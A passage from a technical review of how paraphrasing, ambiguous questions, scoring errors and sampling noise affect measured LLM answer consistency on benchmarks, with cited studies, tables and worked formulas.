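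Rewording had little clear effect on how often the models chose the person or animal.

| Model | Original | Reworded | 95% confidence interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.7% | 11.7% | −6.3 to +0.3 points |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 17.4% | 19.5% | −4.8 to +9.1 points |
| Kimi K3 | 16.7% | 15.7% | −5.6 to +3.8 points |

These are averages over all the questions, so changes in opposite directions could cancel out, as they did for Qwen-3 1.7B on TruthfulQA. The paper doesn't report how many individual questions flipped, or the results before the judges removed 23 rewordings.

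Measuring the surviving share precisely for a current frontier model would take many more questions than the 989 from GSM8K that Faghih and colleagues used. If the true share is about 50%, an auditor needs roughly 96 flips to estimate it to within 10 percentage points. A model that flips on 2% of questions would have to answer about 4,800 questions to produce that many flips, and a model that flips on 1% would have to answer about 9,600.

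## How many answer changes come from questions that have more than one reasonable answer?

No published audit gives a general figure for the share of answer changes that come from ambiguous questions. The available evidence suggests it could be anywhere from a few per cent to more than half, depending on how many ambiguous questions a test contains and how much more often a model changes its answer on them than on clear questions.

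Ambiguous questions don't always cause answer changes, though. A model can interpret an ambiguous question the same way in every wording, so a stable answer doesn't show that the question is clear.

### Ambiguity in the question or in the rewording

An ambiguity may appear in every wording of a question, only in the canonical wording, or only in a paraphrase. An auditor should repair the test differently in each case.

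*Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the question "The most populous city in Punjab is how large (area wise)?" Punjab is both a Pakistani province, whose most populous city is Lahore, and an Indian state, whose most populous city is Ludhiana. A faithful paraphrase keeps this ambiguity, so a model could give Lahore's area for one wording and Ludhiana's for another. Both answers are defensible, but the answer key has only one. The auditor should remove the question and all its paraphrases.

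A rewording can also settle an ambiguity. One task in MBPP, a set of short programming problems, is to find the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. For a list containing 3, 7.5 and "apple", a program could return 7.5 as the largest number or 3 as the largest integer. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 always chose the largest number, but the benchmark's tests require the largest integer. If a rewording said "find the largest integer", the model would be right to change its program.

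Here the rewording is better than the original, but a simple audit can easily handle it wrongly. An auditor who requires the two wordings to be interchangeable will delete the rewording and leave the ambiguous original in the test. If the auditor requires only that the expected answer stay correct, the rewording will stay in the test and the answer change will count against the model. It is better to correct the original wording or drop the question.

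In the remaining case, the rewording creates the ambiguity. Suppose the original is "Mia phoned Ana after Ana's exam. Who sat the exam?" and the paraphrase changes "Ana's exam" to "her exam". The answer could now be Mia or Ana. The original question is unambiguous, so the auditor should delete only the paraphrase, as with any other invalid paraphrase.

How often an ambiguous question causes flips depends on how consistently the model chooses the same reading. Suppose a question has two readings with different answers, and the model chooses the first with probability p in each wording, independently. Its answers to two wordings will then differ with probability 2p(1 − p). That is 50% if it chooses each reading equally often, 18% if it chooses one of them 90% of the time, and zero if it always chooses the same one.

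### Flip rates on clear and ambiguous questions

Two studies of the same moral scenarios seem to disagree about whether ambiguity makes models less consistent. In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) wrote 687 scenarios with one clearly better action, such as slowing down for a pedestrian, and 680 dilemmas, such as whether to help a terminally ill parent die. They gave each one to 28 models in six forms, combining three question templates with two option orders. Most models were much less certain about the dilemmas, but their inconsistency across the six forms did not change significantly.

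*Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) used two of these templates with nine newer models. In one, the model picked action A or B, and in the other, it answered yes or no when asked if it preferred one action to the other. The table shows how often the preferred action changed between the two templates.

| Model | Clear scenarios | Ambiguous scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.9% | 17.1% |
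| ChatGPT | 3.8% | 34.9% |
| GLM4 | 0.0% | 14.0% |
| Qwen-turbo | 15.4% | 30.7% |
| Llama3-8B | 9.3% | 21.0% |
| Llama3-70B | 0.3% | 15.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 1.6% | 45.7% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.9% | 18.4% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 0.0% | 22.5% |

The average flip rate was 3.6% on the clear scenarios and 24.4% on the ambiguous ones. Mistral-7B's answers to the two forms of each dilemma agreed no more often than unrelated answers would. In 68% of its answers, it chose the action that the benchmark treats as common sense, and two independent sets of answers with that average would differ on about 44% of questions.

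Different measures could explain much of the apparent disagreement. Scherrer and colleagues compared the probabilities of the two actions across question forms, while the table counts changes in the chosen action. Suppose a model gives an action 55% probability in one form and 45% in another. Its chosen action changes, but its consistency score under the probability measure stays above 0.99 out of 1. Many of the extra flips on dilemmas may therefore come from near-ties.

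The models also chose the sensible action 92% to 100% of the time in the clear scenarios, so few of their answers could have changed between versions of a question. Neither study used free paraphrases. Switching from a choice between A and B to a yes-or-no question may change a model's answers more than rewording the same question would.

*Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) tested models on about 8,000 questions written by GPT-4, including paraphrases and translations. The questions covered controversial topics such as euthanasia and uncontroversial ones such as national parks. Models were more consistent on the uncontroversial topics, both across paraphrases and across related questions. The published figures for this gap cover only related questions, where Llama-3 70B was more than twice as consistent on uncontroversial topics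 and GPT-4o was about 17% more consistent.

Faulty paraphrases probably don't explain this gap. Two authors read the English paraphrases and found that only 3 of 657 on controversial topics, and none of 396 on uncontroversial ones, changed the meaning. For the other languages, bilingual annotators judged whether all the paraphrases in each question's set had the same meaning. They were much stricter, but accepted similar shares of the controversial (70%) and uncontroversial (69%) sets.

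A controversial question can still be clear. People disagree about the answer to "Is euthanasia morally acceptable?" even though its meaning is plain. The Punjab question is ambiguous, but it has a definite answer once the reader knows which Punjab is meant. The results from Moore and colleagues may not apply to ambiguous questions like this one.

The evidence is weaker for ordinary benchmarks. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* reports that models were less consistent across paraphrases on two multiple-choice benchmarks, OpenBookQA and especially RACE, than on the others it covers. It suggests that more complex and ambiguous questions might explain this, but doesn't measure how many questions were ambiguous.

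### Ambiguous questions with stable answers

Richter and Papadakis tested directly whether unclear instructions make a model's output vary. They used versions of programming tasks that other researchers had deliberately made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B wrote several programs for each task, and Richter and Papadakis ran each task's programs to see whether they behaved alike.

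Inconsistency was, on average, 2.79 times as high on the underspecified tasks as on the originals. Yet when a model wrote ten programs for each underspecified MBPP task, all ten behaved the same way on 50% to 73% of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of fault. With 25 programs per task, the range was 24% to 62%.

A model can write ten matching programs for a task and still have more than one reading of it. If it chose another reading 26% of the time, all ten would still match in about 5% of cases. Richter and Papadakis calculate that ruling out a reading with a 1% chance of appearing would take about 300 programs per task.

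The study also used identical prompts each time, so it measured sampling noise rather than answer changes under paraphrase. A model that always answers according to one reading of a given prompt might switch to another when the wording changes.

The reading that a model consistently chose was often wrong. On 23% to 55% of the underspecified MBPP tasks, all ten programs behaved alike and were all wrong, compared with 10% to 16% of the original MBPP tasks. But on LiveCodeBench, a set of harder competition problems, models were consistently wrong on 18% to 32% of the original tasks, and making the tasks less specific hardly changed this. Consistent wrong answers can therefore come from difficulty as well as ambiguity.

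That is a problem for an attempt to use consistent errors to identify ambiguous questions. In *Causal Understanding by LLMs*, Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci (2025) had seven small models classify sentences from medical abstracts as describing a direct cause, a conditional cause, a correlation or no relationship. GPT-4o-mini wrote five paraphrases of each sentence. On 60% to 75% of questions, depending on the model, the answers were mostly the same across paraphrases and mostly wrong. Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the questions are inherently ambiguous.

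A model that gave the same answer to every question would also produce this result. In the original dataset, 34% of the sentences describe a correlation, so a model that always answered "correlation" would be perfectly consistent and wrong on the other 66%, which is within the reported range. A model that always answered "no relationship" would be consistently wrong on 58%. This behavior is quite plausible because the models' accuracy was between 17.5% and 32.8%, and random guessing would give 25%.

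Two other details are evidence against widespread ambiguity. Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues trained a separate classifier on the human labels, and it reproduced them with an F1 score of 0.97, where 1 is perfect. That would be hard if most sentences had no clear label, although a classifier can learn an arbitrary convention. The researchers also noticed that the misclassified sentences often contained hedges such as "may influence", but the test defines a conditional cause as one described with hedging words, so a hedge should help to identify the correct category.

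### Attempts to count ambiguous questions

The largest manual clean-up covers 15 benchmarks but doesn't count ambiguous questions separately. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) gave each question to several leading models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They removed 662 of 3,662 questions (18%), more than half of them from one benchmark of questions about images. They removed 10% of the 3,062 text questions, ranging from none on two logic benchmarks to 34% on one reading-comprehension benchmark.

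These removals also include contradictory questions, questions with missing information and questions too open-ended for anyone to list every acceptable answer. One contradictory GSM8K problem begins with ten cattle stalls and later mentions twenty. But the method misses an ambiguous question if every model answers using the answer key's reading. The true share of ambiguous questions could therefore be lower or higher than the removal rate.

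Vendrow and colleagues attribute more than half of the models' errors on most of these benchmarks to faulty questions or labels. After the clean-up, the models still made genuine errors on nearly every type of task. But each question appeared in only one wording, so the study doesn't show how many answer changes the faulty questions would have caused.

Faulty questions could account for the mismatches that remain in the GSM8K comparison by Faghih and colleagues, who used a second judge to screen the paraphrases but did not remove ambiguous original questions. Vendrow and colleagues removed 26 of 300 GSM8K questions, or about 9%. At that rate, the 989 questions in the comparison would include about 86 faulty ones. GPT-4.1 still had about 19 mismatches after screening, so all of them could in principle be on faulty questions, but nobody seems to have checked.

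The earlier formula for invalid paraphrases also gives a rough idea of how much ambiguity could matter. If q is the share of questions that are ambiguous, and a model's answer flips r times as often on them as on clear questions, their share of all flips is

qr / (qr + 1 − q)

The table shows the results of this formula for three ratios from the studies above. The lowest is the rise in inconsistency on the programming tasks, the middle one is the average for the nine models on moral scenarios, and the highest is GPT-4's ratio on those scenarios.

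| Flip rate on ambiguous questions ÷ rate on clear ones (r) | 1% ambiguous | 5% ambiguous | 10% ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 3% | 13% | 24% |
| 6.8 | 6% | 26% | 43% |
| 19 | 16% | 50% | 68% |

None of these ratios comes from paraphrases of ordinary benchmark questions. GPT-4's ratio is also very uncertain, because its answers flipped on only about six of the clear scenarios. As with invalid paraphrases, though, the share of answer changes that come from ambiguous questions is largest for models that rarely change their answers to clear ones.

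Reading a sample of flips and counting how many involve ambiguity would be more direct. Madhwal and colleagues manually analysed 100 examples, but they compared a model's direct answer with the answer it gave when guided through a fixed series of smaller questions, rather than its answers to paraphrases. They sorted the disagreements by whether the smaller questions had helped, hurt or left both answers wrong, so their categories don't isolate ambiguity. For GPT-5.1, both answers were wrong in 67% of disagreements, which the paper attributes to gaps in knowledge.

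An ambiguous question could fall into any of these categories. The Punjab question, for example, appears in the paper as a knowledge gap. GPT-5.1 first answered 159 km² and then, after naming Lahore, 1,772 km². The answer key has 310 km², which fits Ludhiana but is far too small for Lahore, so the model may have answered for Pakistan's Punjab instead of India's.

In another published example, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its answer for the tallest building in California from the Wilshire Grand Center to Salesforce Tower. The paper counts this as an error caused by outdated information, but the Wilshire Grand Center is taller if its spire counts, while Salesforce Tower has the higher roof. Madhwal and colleagues had already removed 55 of 1,488 questions, partly for lack of clarity, so a deliberate filter can miss ambiguous questions. The published examples are illustrations and can't be used to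 estimate how many remain.

A proper estimate would need several people to answer each canonical question independently, without seeing the answer key. Researchers could then compare flip rates on questions where people agreed with those on questions where they gave different but defensible answers.

### Whether ambiguity excuses a flip

If both answers are defensible, switching between them doesn't show that the model misunderstood either wording, which is a good reason to exclude ambiguous questions from a test of understanding. Vendrow and colleagues define reliability only for clear and unambiguous questions, so every wrong answer in their cleaned tests should be caused by the model rather than the question.

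People change their answers too. Moore and colleagues gave paraphrased questions on controversial topics to 81 people and found that the large models were at least as consistent as the people. The comparison probably exaggerates human inconsistency, because people could answer only yes or no, while the researchers could measure small shifts in a model's probabilities. Moore and colleagues also note that variation can be useful, for example when a model is meant to represent a population with mixed opinions.

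The opposing argument is that ambiguity doesn't explain why a change in phrasing should decide which of two available answers a model gives. A user who sees only one answer may not realise that another wording would have changed it. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) makes this case for legal interpretation, where people might consult a model about the ordinary meaning of a disputed term. All the models in the study were inconsistent across nine forms of the same question. Adding a negation to one form shifted the rate at which two 70-billion-parameter Llama models judged a case "Covered" by 44 and 46 percentage points.

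Some of that shift may come from trouble with negation, which would be a fault even on a clear question. Whatever the cause, someone who wants a particular ruling could keep rewording the question until the model gives it, which the paper calls "prompt shopping". Disputes over meaning tend to involve terms people can reasonably read in different ways, so excusing every changed answer on an ambiguous question would excuse many of the failures that matter most in those disputes.

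On this view, a model should state which reading it has chosen, give an answer for each reading or ask what the user means. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models recognise ambiguity but rarely ask for clarification. Giving models relevant passages doesn't remove the need to ask, because the passages can't show what the user meant. In the paper's tests, the passages raised average accuracy from 54% to 67% on clear questions but only from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones.

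Many tests prevent a model from responding in any of these ways. Models could answer the moral scenarios only with "A" or "B", or "yes" or "no", and Madhwal and colleagues told models to give a single best answer even when uncertain. When an answer changes under these rules, we can't tell whether the model would have mentioned the ambiguity in normal use.

Counting changed answers as errors, with no credit for asking clarifying questions, could also favour a model that picks one reading without saying so. Richter and Papadakis simulated a system that asks a question only when a model's programs for the same task behave differently. These questions raised GPT-4.1-mini's success rate on ambiguous MBPP tasks from 36% to 51%, compared with 76% on the original tasks. The inconsistency was useful because it was the system's only signal that the instructions were unclear. But on 23% of the ambiguous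 tasks, the model's first programs all behaved alike and were all wrong, so the system never asked.

The two positions are partly about different skills. A test of whether a model understands rewordings should leave out answer changes on ambiguous questions. A test of whether people can rely on the model's answers should include them, and should give credit when the model states which interpretation it is using or asks for clarification. Neither test should penalise a model for changing its answer when the rewording removes the ambiguity.

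## How much of the measured change is scoring error or chance?

Scoring error can cause nearly all the variation in a model's average score when the answer format changes. No study seems to have measured how much of the variation it causes when only the question's wording changes. The effect of chance depends on the task. Two studies compared rewordings with repeats of identical prompts. Chance explained about 3% of the variance between wordings in one, and roughly half of the change in the other.

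### Right answers that a program misreads

A scoring program has to find the answer in a model's reply and compare it with the key, and either step can fail. In an example from Hua and colleagues, the key has "50 years" and the model replies "Fifty years". The program counts matching words, so this correct reply gets half marks.

Log-likelihood scoring picks the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, regardless of what the model would write. This can record the wrong answer if the prompt asks for a different format from the one being scored. For example, Hua and colleagues use one prompt that requires the reply "I have chosen option [choice]", so the most likely first word is "I". If the program compares only the probabilities of starting with A, B, C or D, it compares four unlikely openings, and the most likely of these may not be the option the model would name.

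If the scoring program misreads a reply, it creates a flip only when the error affects some wordings and not others. If it misreads every reply in the same way, the result never changes, and a real flip could go unnoticed. But if a model is always right and the program wrongly rejects each reply independently with probability e, the results for two wordings differ with probability 2e(1 − e), which is about 10% when e is 5%.

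Even a low rate of scoring error matters when a model is consistent. If a scoring program misreads 1% of replies at random, the majority answer across paraphrases rarely changes, but the misread canonical replies add about one percentage point to the mismatch rate. That hardly affects a model with a rate of 20%, but it would be about a third of the 3.1% that Faghih and colleagues measured for GPT-4.1 on GSM8K.

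Real scoring error rates can be far higher. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) asked 36 models to end each reply with "Final answer:" followed by the answer. They compared a pattern-matching program's scores with labels from a large language model that agreed with human evaluators 97.5% of the time. The program matched those labels on 94% of replies for GSM8K, but only 73% for MATH and 67% for CoQA, a test of questions about a passage.

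The next table shows, in percentage points, how much the program's errors raised or lowered some models' measured accuracy. It gives separate figures for replies where the program could not extract an answer and replies where it extracted one but compared it wrongly with the key.

| Model and task | Total change | No answer extracted | Wrong comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B, mathematics | −30.4 | −29.0 | −1.4 |
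| Qwen-3 32B, multiple choice | −23.8 | −0.5 | −23.3 |
| Gemma-3 4B, answers from a passage | −30.8 | 0.0 | −30.8 |
| Gemma-3 4B, multiple choice | +0.3 | −0.2 | +0.5 |

Larger models generally followed the format better, but they didn't always lose less accuracy. On multiple choice, Qwen-3 4B lost only 3.2 points, while the 32B model lost 23.8. Scoring error could therefore distort a comparison between small and large models in either direction. Each question had only one wording, so these figures measure how misread answers affected accuracy, not how often answers changed between wordings.

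### Twelve templates, scored two ways

Hua and colleagues tested whether better scoring makes models look more consistent. They ran seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each benchmark. They scored the replies with conventional programs and then with a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which judged whether each reply matched the answer key.

The difference was largest on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test. Under log-likelihood scoring, the accuracy of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When a language model judged the answers, the standard deviation was 0.005. Random guessing among four options would score 25%, so the scoring program probably failed to identify the model's answers under some templates.

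The paper also gives Gemma-2's accuracy range under the judge as 0.17, but twelve scores with a standard deviation of 0.005 can't be more than about 0.025 apart. The 0.17 may be a misprint for 0.017.

Better scoring also made the ranking of models more stable. The table shows the average rank correlation between templates, where 1 means the models rank in the same order under both templates.

| Benchmark | Program | Judge, same models | Judge, all seven models |
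|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | – |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SimpleQA | – | – | 0.81 |

The first two columns give the fairer comparison because, for the three multiple-choice tests at the top, they cover only four small open models. The last column adds three commercial models, which were more accurate than the small ones on ARC-Challenge under the judge, and a wide gap in ability keeps a ranking stable whatever the template. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the judge raised the correlation among the four small models only to 0.50, slightly lower than if the first and second models swapped places and the third and fourth did too.

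On MATH, the program did as well as the judge because it could recognise equivalent mathematical expressions. The problem is therefore rigid matching, which a carefully written program can avoid.

Using a language model as the judge can also add scoring error. On ARC-Challenge, Gemini 2.0 Flash's standard deviation across templates was 0.005 when GPT-4o-mini judged its answers and 0.020 when Gemini judged its own. The choice of judge made little difference for the other six models.

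### Stable averages and changing answers

Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of scoring, but their human check only partly supports this. Three students scored one model's replies to 50 questions from each benchmark, under all 12 templates. Correctness changed between templates for 80 of the 300 questions, an any-flip rate of 27%. The rate ranged from 12% on SimpleQA to 48% on GPQA Diamond.

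Average accuracy can hide these changes, because gains on some questions offset losses on others. The standard deviation across templates measures only the variation in the net result.

For Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, the size of the hidden change can be estimated. The students' marks gave a kappa of 0.77 between templates. If the model was right about 90% of the time, two templates chosen at random would agree by chance on 82% of questions. A kappa of 0.77 means that the templates removed 77% of the remaining disagreement, so they still disagreed on about

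(1 − 0.77) × 18% ≈ 4%

of questions. ARC-Challenge has about 1,200 test questions. If 4% of them changed between two templates, with gains and losses equally likely, the standard deviation across templates would be about 0.004. Hua and colleagues measured 0.005. Their very small figure is therefore just what one would expect if one answer in 25 changed between any two templates.

The 27% also needs careful interpretation, because twelve templates give the answer to each question many chances to change. The overall kappa of 0.81 implies that two templates disagreed on at most about 9% of questions. Some of these disagreements may still be scoring errors, because the students were told to mark ambiguous replies wrong. On MATH, the templates also used different worked examples, which could have changed the answers.

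More importantly, the templates left the questions unchanged. Some labelled the options with numbers instead of letters, and those for SimpleQA added a line such as "Put your analytical lens on". Changes to the answer format are especially likely to cause errors when the scoring program expects one format. Scoring error probably causes a smaller share of the flips in tests that reword the question and keep the format fixed, but this study can't show how much smaller.

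### Repeating each wording

To separate sampling noise from the effect of wording, researchers can give the model each wording several times and compare how much its answers vary within a wording with how much they vary between wordings.

Suppose a model has probability a of answering correctly in one wording and b in another. Two replies to the first wording differ in correctness with probability 2a(1 − a), and two replies to the second with probability 2b(1 − b). One reply to each wording will differ with probability a(1 − b) + b(1 − a). Subtracting the average of the two within-wording rates from this between-wording rate leaves

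(a − b)²

This excess is the change due to wording. If a is 80% and b is 60%, single replies to the two wordings differ 44% of the time. Two replies to the same wording differ 40% of the time on average, so the excess is only 4 percentage points. A test with one reply per wording would measure the full 44%.

Several repeats are needed because each estimate is noisy. If a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly, its accuracy over eight replies has a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points. Thomas and Thomas used eight replies for each wording of their theorems and found that chance explained little of the inconsistency in the two Claude models.

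### Robot scores and shopping lists

*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* directly compares repeats with paraphrases. Models score a robot's progress from 1 to 5. The main results use one call per wording, with random sampling on for most models. As a check, the researchers gave 300 pairs of a robot recording and an instruction to the same model ten times each.

| Model | Standard deviation, paraphrases | Standard deviation, repeats | Repeats' share of variance |
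|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.86 | 0.14 | 3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.79 | 0.16 | 4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.54 | 0.11 | 4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.51 | 0.10 | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.47 | 0.09 | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 4% |
| RoboReward-8B | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0% |
| Average | 0.52 | 0.09 | 3% |

The last column compares the squares of the standard deviations because variances add. On average, variation between repeated calls accounts for 0.09² ÷ 0.52², or about 3%, of the variance across paraphrases. If even one of a pair's ten scores differs by a point, the standard deviation for that pair is at least 0.3. An average of 0.09 therefore means that at least 70% of the pairs got the same score all ten times.

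Faulty paraphrases probably don't explain much of the remaining variation either. Human annotators checked 169 paraphrases that had passed the study's filter and found that only one had changed the meaning. This is some of the clearest evidence that wording itself can change a model's judgement. However, the researchers didn't recalculate their main measure, how often a score switches between failure and success, to account for the repeats.

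Chance matters much more for shopping recommendations. In *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*, Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to search the web and recommend brands. They measured the overlap between two lists by dividing the number of brands in both by the number in either. Lists from repeats of the same prompt overlapped by 0.50 to 0.61 on average, depending on the model and its reasoning effort. Lists from light rewordings, such as "top CRM" for "best CRM" (software for managing customers), overlapped by 0.29, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.36.

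For lists of equal length, the overlap of 0.29 after a light rewording means that about 55% of the brands on one list are missing from the other. With identical prompts, 24% to 33% are missing, so chance accounts for roughly half of the change that the rewording appears to cause.

That estimate is rough because Jack and colleagues measured the repeats on 50 different prompts, and the 20 or so requests they reworded may produce more varied lists. They ran each wording of those requests 20 times, so a control on the same prompts should be possible, but they don't report one. They do report an overlap of 0.14 for rewordings such as "CRM for SaaS startup", but these are invalid paraphrases because they ask for something more specific, and a good model should change its recommendations in response.

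The contrast between the two studies is plausible because a robot's progress usually fits one score better than the others, whereas dozens of brands could reasonably appear on a list, and each web search may return different pages.

### Brittlebench's single runs

Many studies have no repeats. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou and colleagues estimate that changes such as typos, extra quotation marks and paraphrases account for up to half of the variance in a model's right and wrong marks. Their appendix divides the total into three parts:

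total variance = variance between questions + variance between wordings + variance between repeats

They ran each wording of each question only once, so they couldn't estimate how much results vary between repeated runs of the same wording. They assume this variation is small because decoding was nearly deterministic, and they describe their estimate of the effect of wording as an upper limit.

The limit could be far too high if that assumption fails. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering a question correctly, however it is worded. The wording has no effect, and the variance between repeated runs is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. With one run per wording, the calculation attributes all of that variance to the wording.

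Some of Brittlebench's variance may also be scoring error. Its scoring program accepted only answers inside a special tag. When the prompts included worked examples, adding quotation marks around the text lowered Llama-3.1 8B's average score from 33% to 11%. Random guessing would score about 20% to 25% on questions with four or five options, so many replies probably contained no answer the program could extract.

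A model's replies can vary more between repeats of the same prompt than between different prompts. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to think of uses for a plastic bottle, collecting 100 replies from each model to each of ten prompts. Repeats explained 34% of the variance in the number of ideas, and prompts explained 4%. For originality, repeats explained 11% and prompts 36%. But some of the prompts gave the model a creative persona or an example to follow, so the prompt figures don't isolate the effect of paraphrasing. Factual questions should also vary less between repeats than requests for ideas.

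In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that prompts had a very small effect on MMLU, with average accuracy ranging from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompt variants. The prompt terms explained 2.7% of the uncertainty in the average score. Romanou and colleagues attribute more than half of the variance on the same benchmark to prompt changes. The results are compatible because Messing measured the effect on an average, in which flips between right and wrong cancel out, while Romanou and colleagues measured changes in individual marks. Brittlebench's prompt changes were also more disruptive.

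### Greedy decoding and close calls

Deterministic decoding, also called greedy decoding, makes an answer easier to reproduce, but it hides how close the model was to giving another one.

The table shows four true-or-false questions. The first column gives the chance that a model with random sampling answers correctly in the canonical wording and then in a paraphrase. The excess, calculated as before, is the part of the difference due to the wording.

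| Chance of a right answer | Flip with greedy decoding? | Replies differ between wordings | Replies differ within a wording | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% → 95% | No | 9.5% | 9.5% | 0 |
| 90% → 55% | No | 46% | 34% | 12 points |
| 51% → 49% | Yes | 50% | 50% | 0.04 points |
| 95% → 5% | Yes | 90.5% | 9.5% | 81 points |

Under greedy decoding, the last two questions look alike, although the paraphrase barely affected the model on one and reversed its answer on the other. The large drop from 90% to 55% doesn't show up. Repeating the greedy run wouldn't help, because the near-tie would flip the same way each time. A flip can therefore be repeatable without being systematic, since another trivial change of wording might easily reverse it. RoboReward-8B was the only model in the repeat test that used greedy decoding, so its standard deviation of zero across repeats has the same limitation.

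The problem may be worse for models that reason at length. Messing points out that greedy decoding can commit a model to early wording that leads to an answer it wouldn't usually reach.

A hosted model can give different replies to the same prompt even with deterministic decoding, as GPT-4.1-mini's repeat runs on GSM8K showed. Messing cites a study in which differences in computing infrastructure alone produced standard deviations in accuracy of up to nine percentage points.

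*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) recommends averaging over repeated replies. This reduces noise without changing the model's average score, whereas lowering the randomness of the replies can change it. For short answers, researchers can sometimes read the model's probabilities directly and would then see a near-tie between answers without repeating the question. But they would need the probability of each complete answer in the form the model uses, or they would reintroduce the errors of log-likelihood scoring.

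## Are headline sensitivity figures too high or too low?

A headline figure can be too high or too low, depending on what it measures and how a reader interprets it. The change in average accuracy understates how many answers change, because gains and losses cancel. An any-flip rate overstates how often one rewording would change an answer, because each question gets several chances to flip. An audit corrects some of these errors but can introduce another if the auditor checks only the answers that changed.

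### Several figures from one set of answers

Suppose a model answers five questions, each in its canonical wording and in five paraphrases. The last column, θ, is the share of a question's paraphrases that the model gets right.

| Question | Right answer | Canonical wording | Five paraphrases | θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 12 | 12 | 12, 12, 10, 12, 12 | 0.8 |
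| 3 | 20 | 20 | 18, 18, 20, 18, 18 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 | 5, 5, 5, 5, 6 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 9 | 8 | 8, 3, 9, 4, 8 | 0.2 |

Scoring each answer only as right or wrong gives these results:

- The change in average accuracy is zero, because the model gets 60% right both on the canonical wordings and on the paraphrases.
- The mismatch rate is 40%, because the canonical result differs from the majority on questions 3 and 4.
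- The any-flip rate is 80%, because only question 1 has the same result in every wording.
- Paraphrastic consistency is 0.744.

Paraphrastic consistency, or P_C, is the pairwise measure from Srikanth and colleagues described earlier, the chance that two random paraphrases of a question get the same result. For one question, the chance that the first is right and the second wrong is θ(1 − θ), and the reverse order has the same chance. Subtracting both from 1 and averaging over all questions (written E) gives

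P_C = 1 − 2E[θ(1 − θ)]

In the table, θ(1 − θ) is zero for question 1 and 0.16 for each of the others, so the average is 0.128 and P_C is 0.744. Two paraphrases of the same question therefore give different results about 26% of the time.

The quantity θ(1 − θ) is also the variance of the right and wrong marks within one question. The total variance across all the marks has two parts:

total variance = average variance within questions + variance between questions

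Here the total variance is 0.24, of which 0.128 (53%) comes from differences in wording and 0.112 from some questions being harder for the model than others. Srikanth and colleagues ran tests on four sets of reasoning problems, and their results for RoBERTa, an older language model, imply that wording accounted for 37% to 45% of the variance.

These two measures can give very different impressions of the same data. Faghih and colleagues report the chance that two wordings of a GSM8K question get different results (1 − P_C). It is 8% for GPT-4.1 and 23% for Qwen-3 0.6B, so GPT-4.1 looks almost three times as consistent. But the two models look nearly the same when measured by the share of variance in their marks that wording accounts for, which is about 43% for GPT-4.1 and 47% for Qwen, even though GPT-4.1 makes far fewer errors.

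The formula for P_C slightly overstates consistency when there are few paraphrases, because it also compares each paraphrase with itself. Comparing only different paraphrases raises the disagreement in the invented table from 25.6% to 32%. With k paraphrases, the correction multiplies the disagreement by k/(k − 1), which raises it by 50% for three paraphrases and 14% for eight.

The measures differ in the same way on real tests. When Janeiro and colleagues reworded the answer options in ARC-Easy, a science test, a small model changed 102 wrong answers to right and 149 right answers to wrong, but its accuracy fell by only 1.9 points.

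The any-flip rate has the opposite problem. In PSF-Med, the chest X-ray test by Sadanandan and Behzadan, MedGemma-4B changed its answer on at least one paraphrase for 12.4% of questions with three paraphrases, 15.1% of those with four and 18.2% of those with five. The chance of a flip on any single paraphrase was 4.8%, which is the figure to use for how often one rewording matters. Even 18.2% is too low as an estimate of how often some possible wording would change the answer, because five paraphrases cover very few of the possibilities.

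### Changes that right-or-wrong scoring hides

Question 5 in the invented table gets four wrong answers across its paraphrases: 8, 3, 4 and 8. Right-or-wrong scoring counts all four as the same. Counting different numbers as different answers raises the average disagreement between paraphrases from 25.6% to 33.6%.

Faghih and colleagues calculated disagreement both ways for their mathematics benchmarks.

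| Model and benchmark | Right or wrong only | Different values counted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, GSM8K | 8% | 10% |
| Llama-3 8B, GSM8K | 17% | 29% |
| GPT-4.1, MATH-500 | 3% | 5% |
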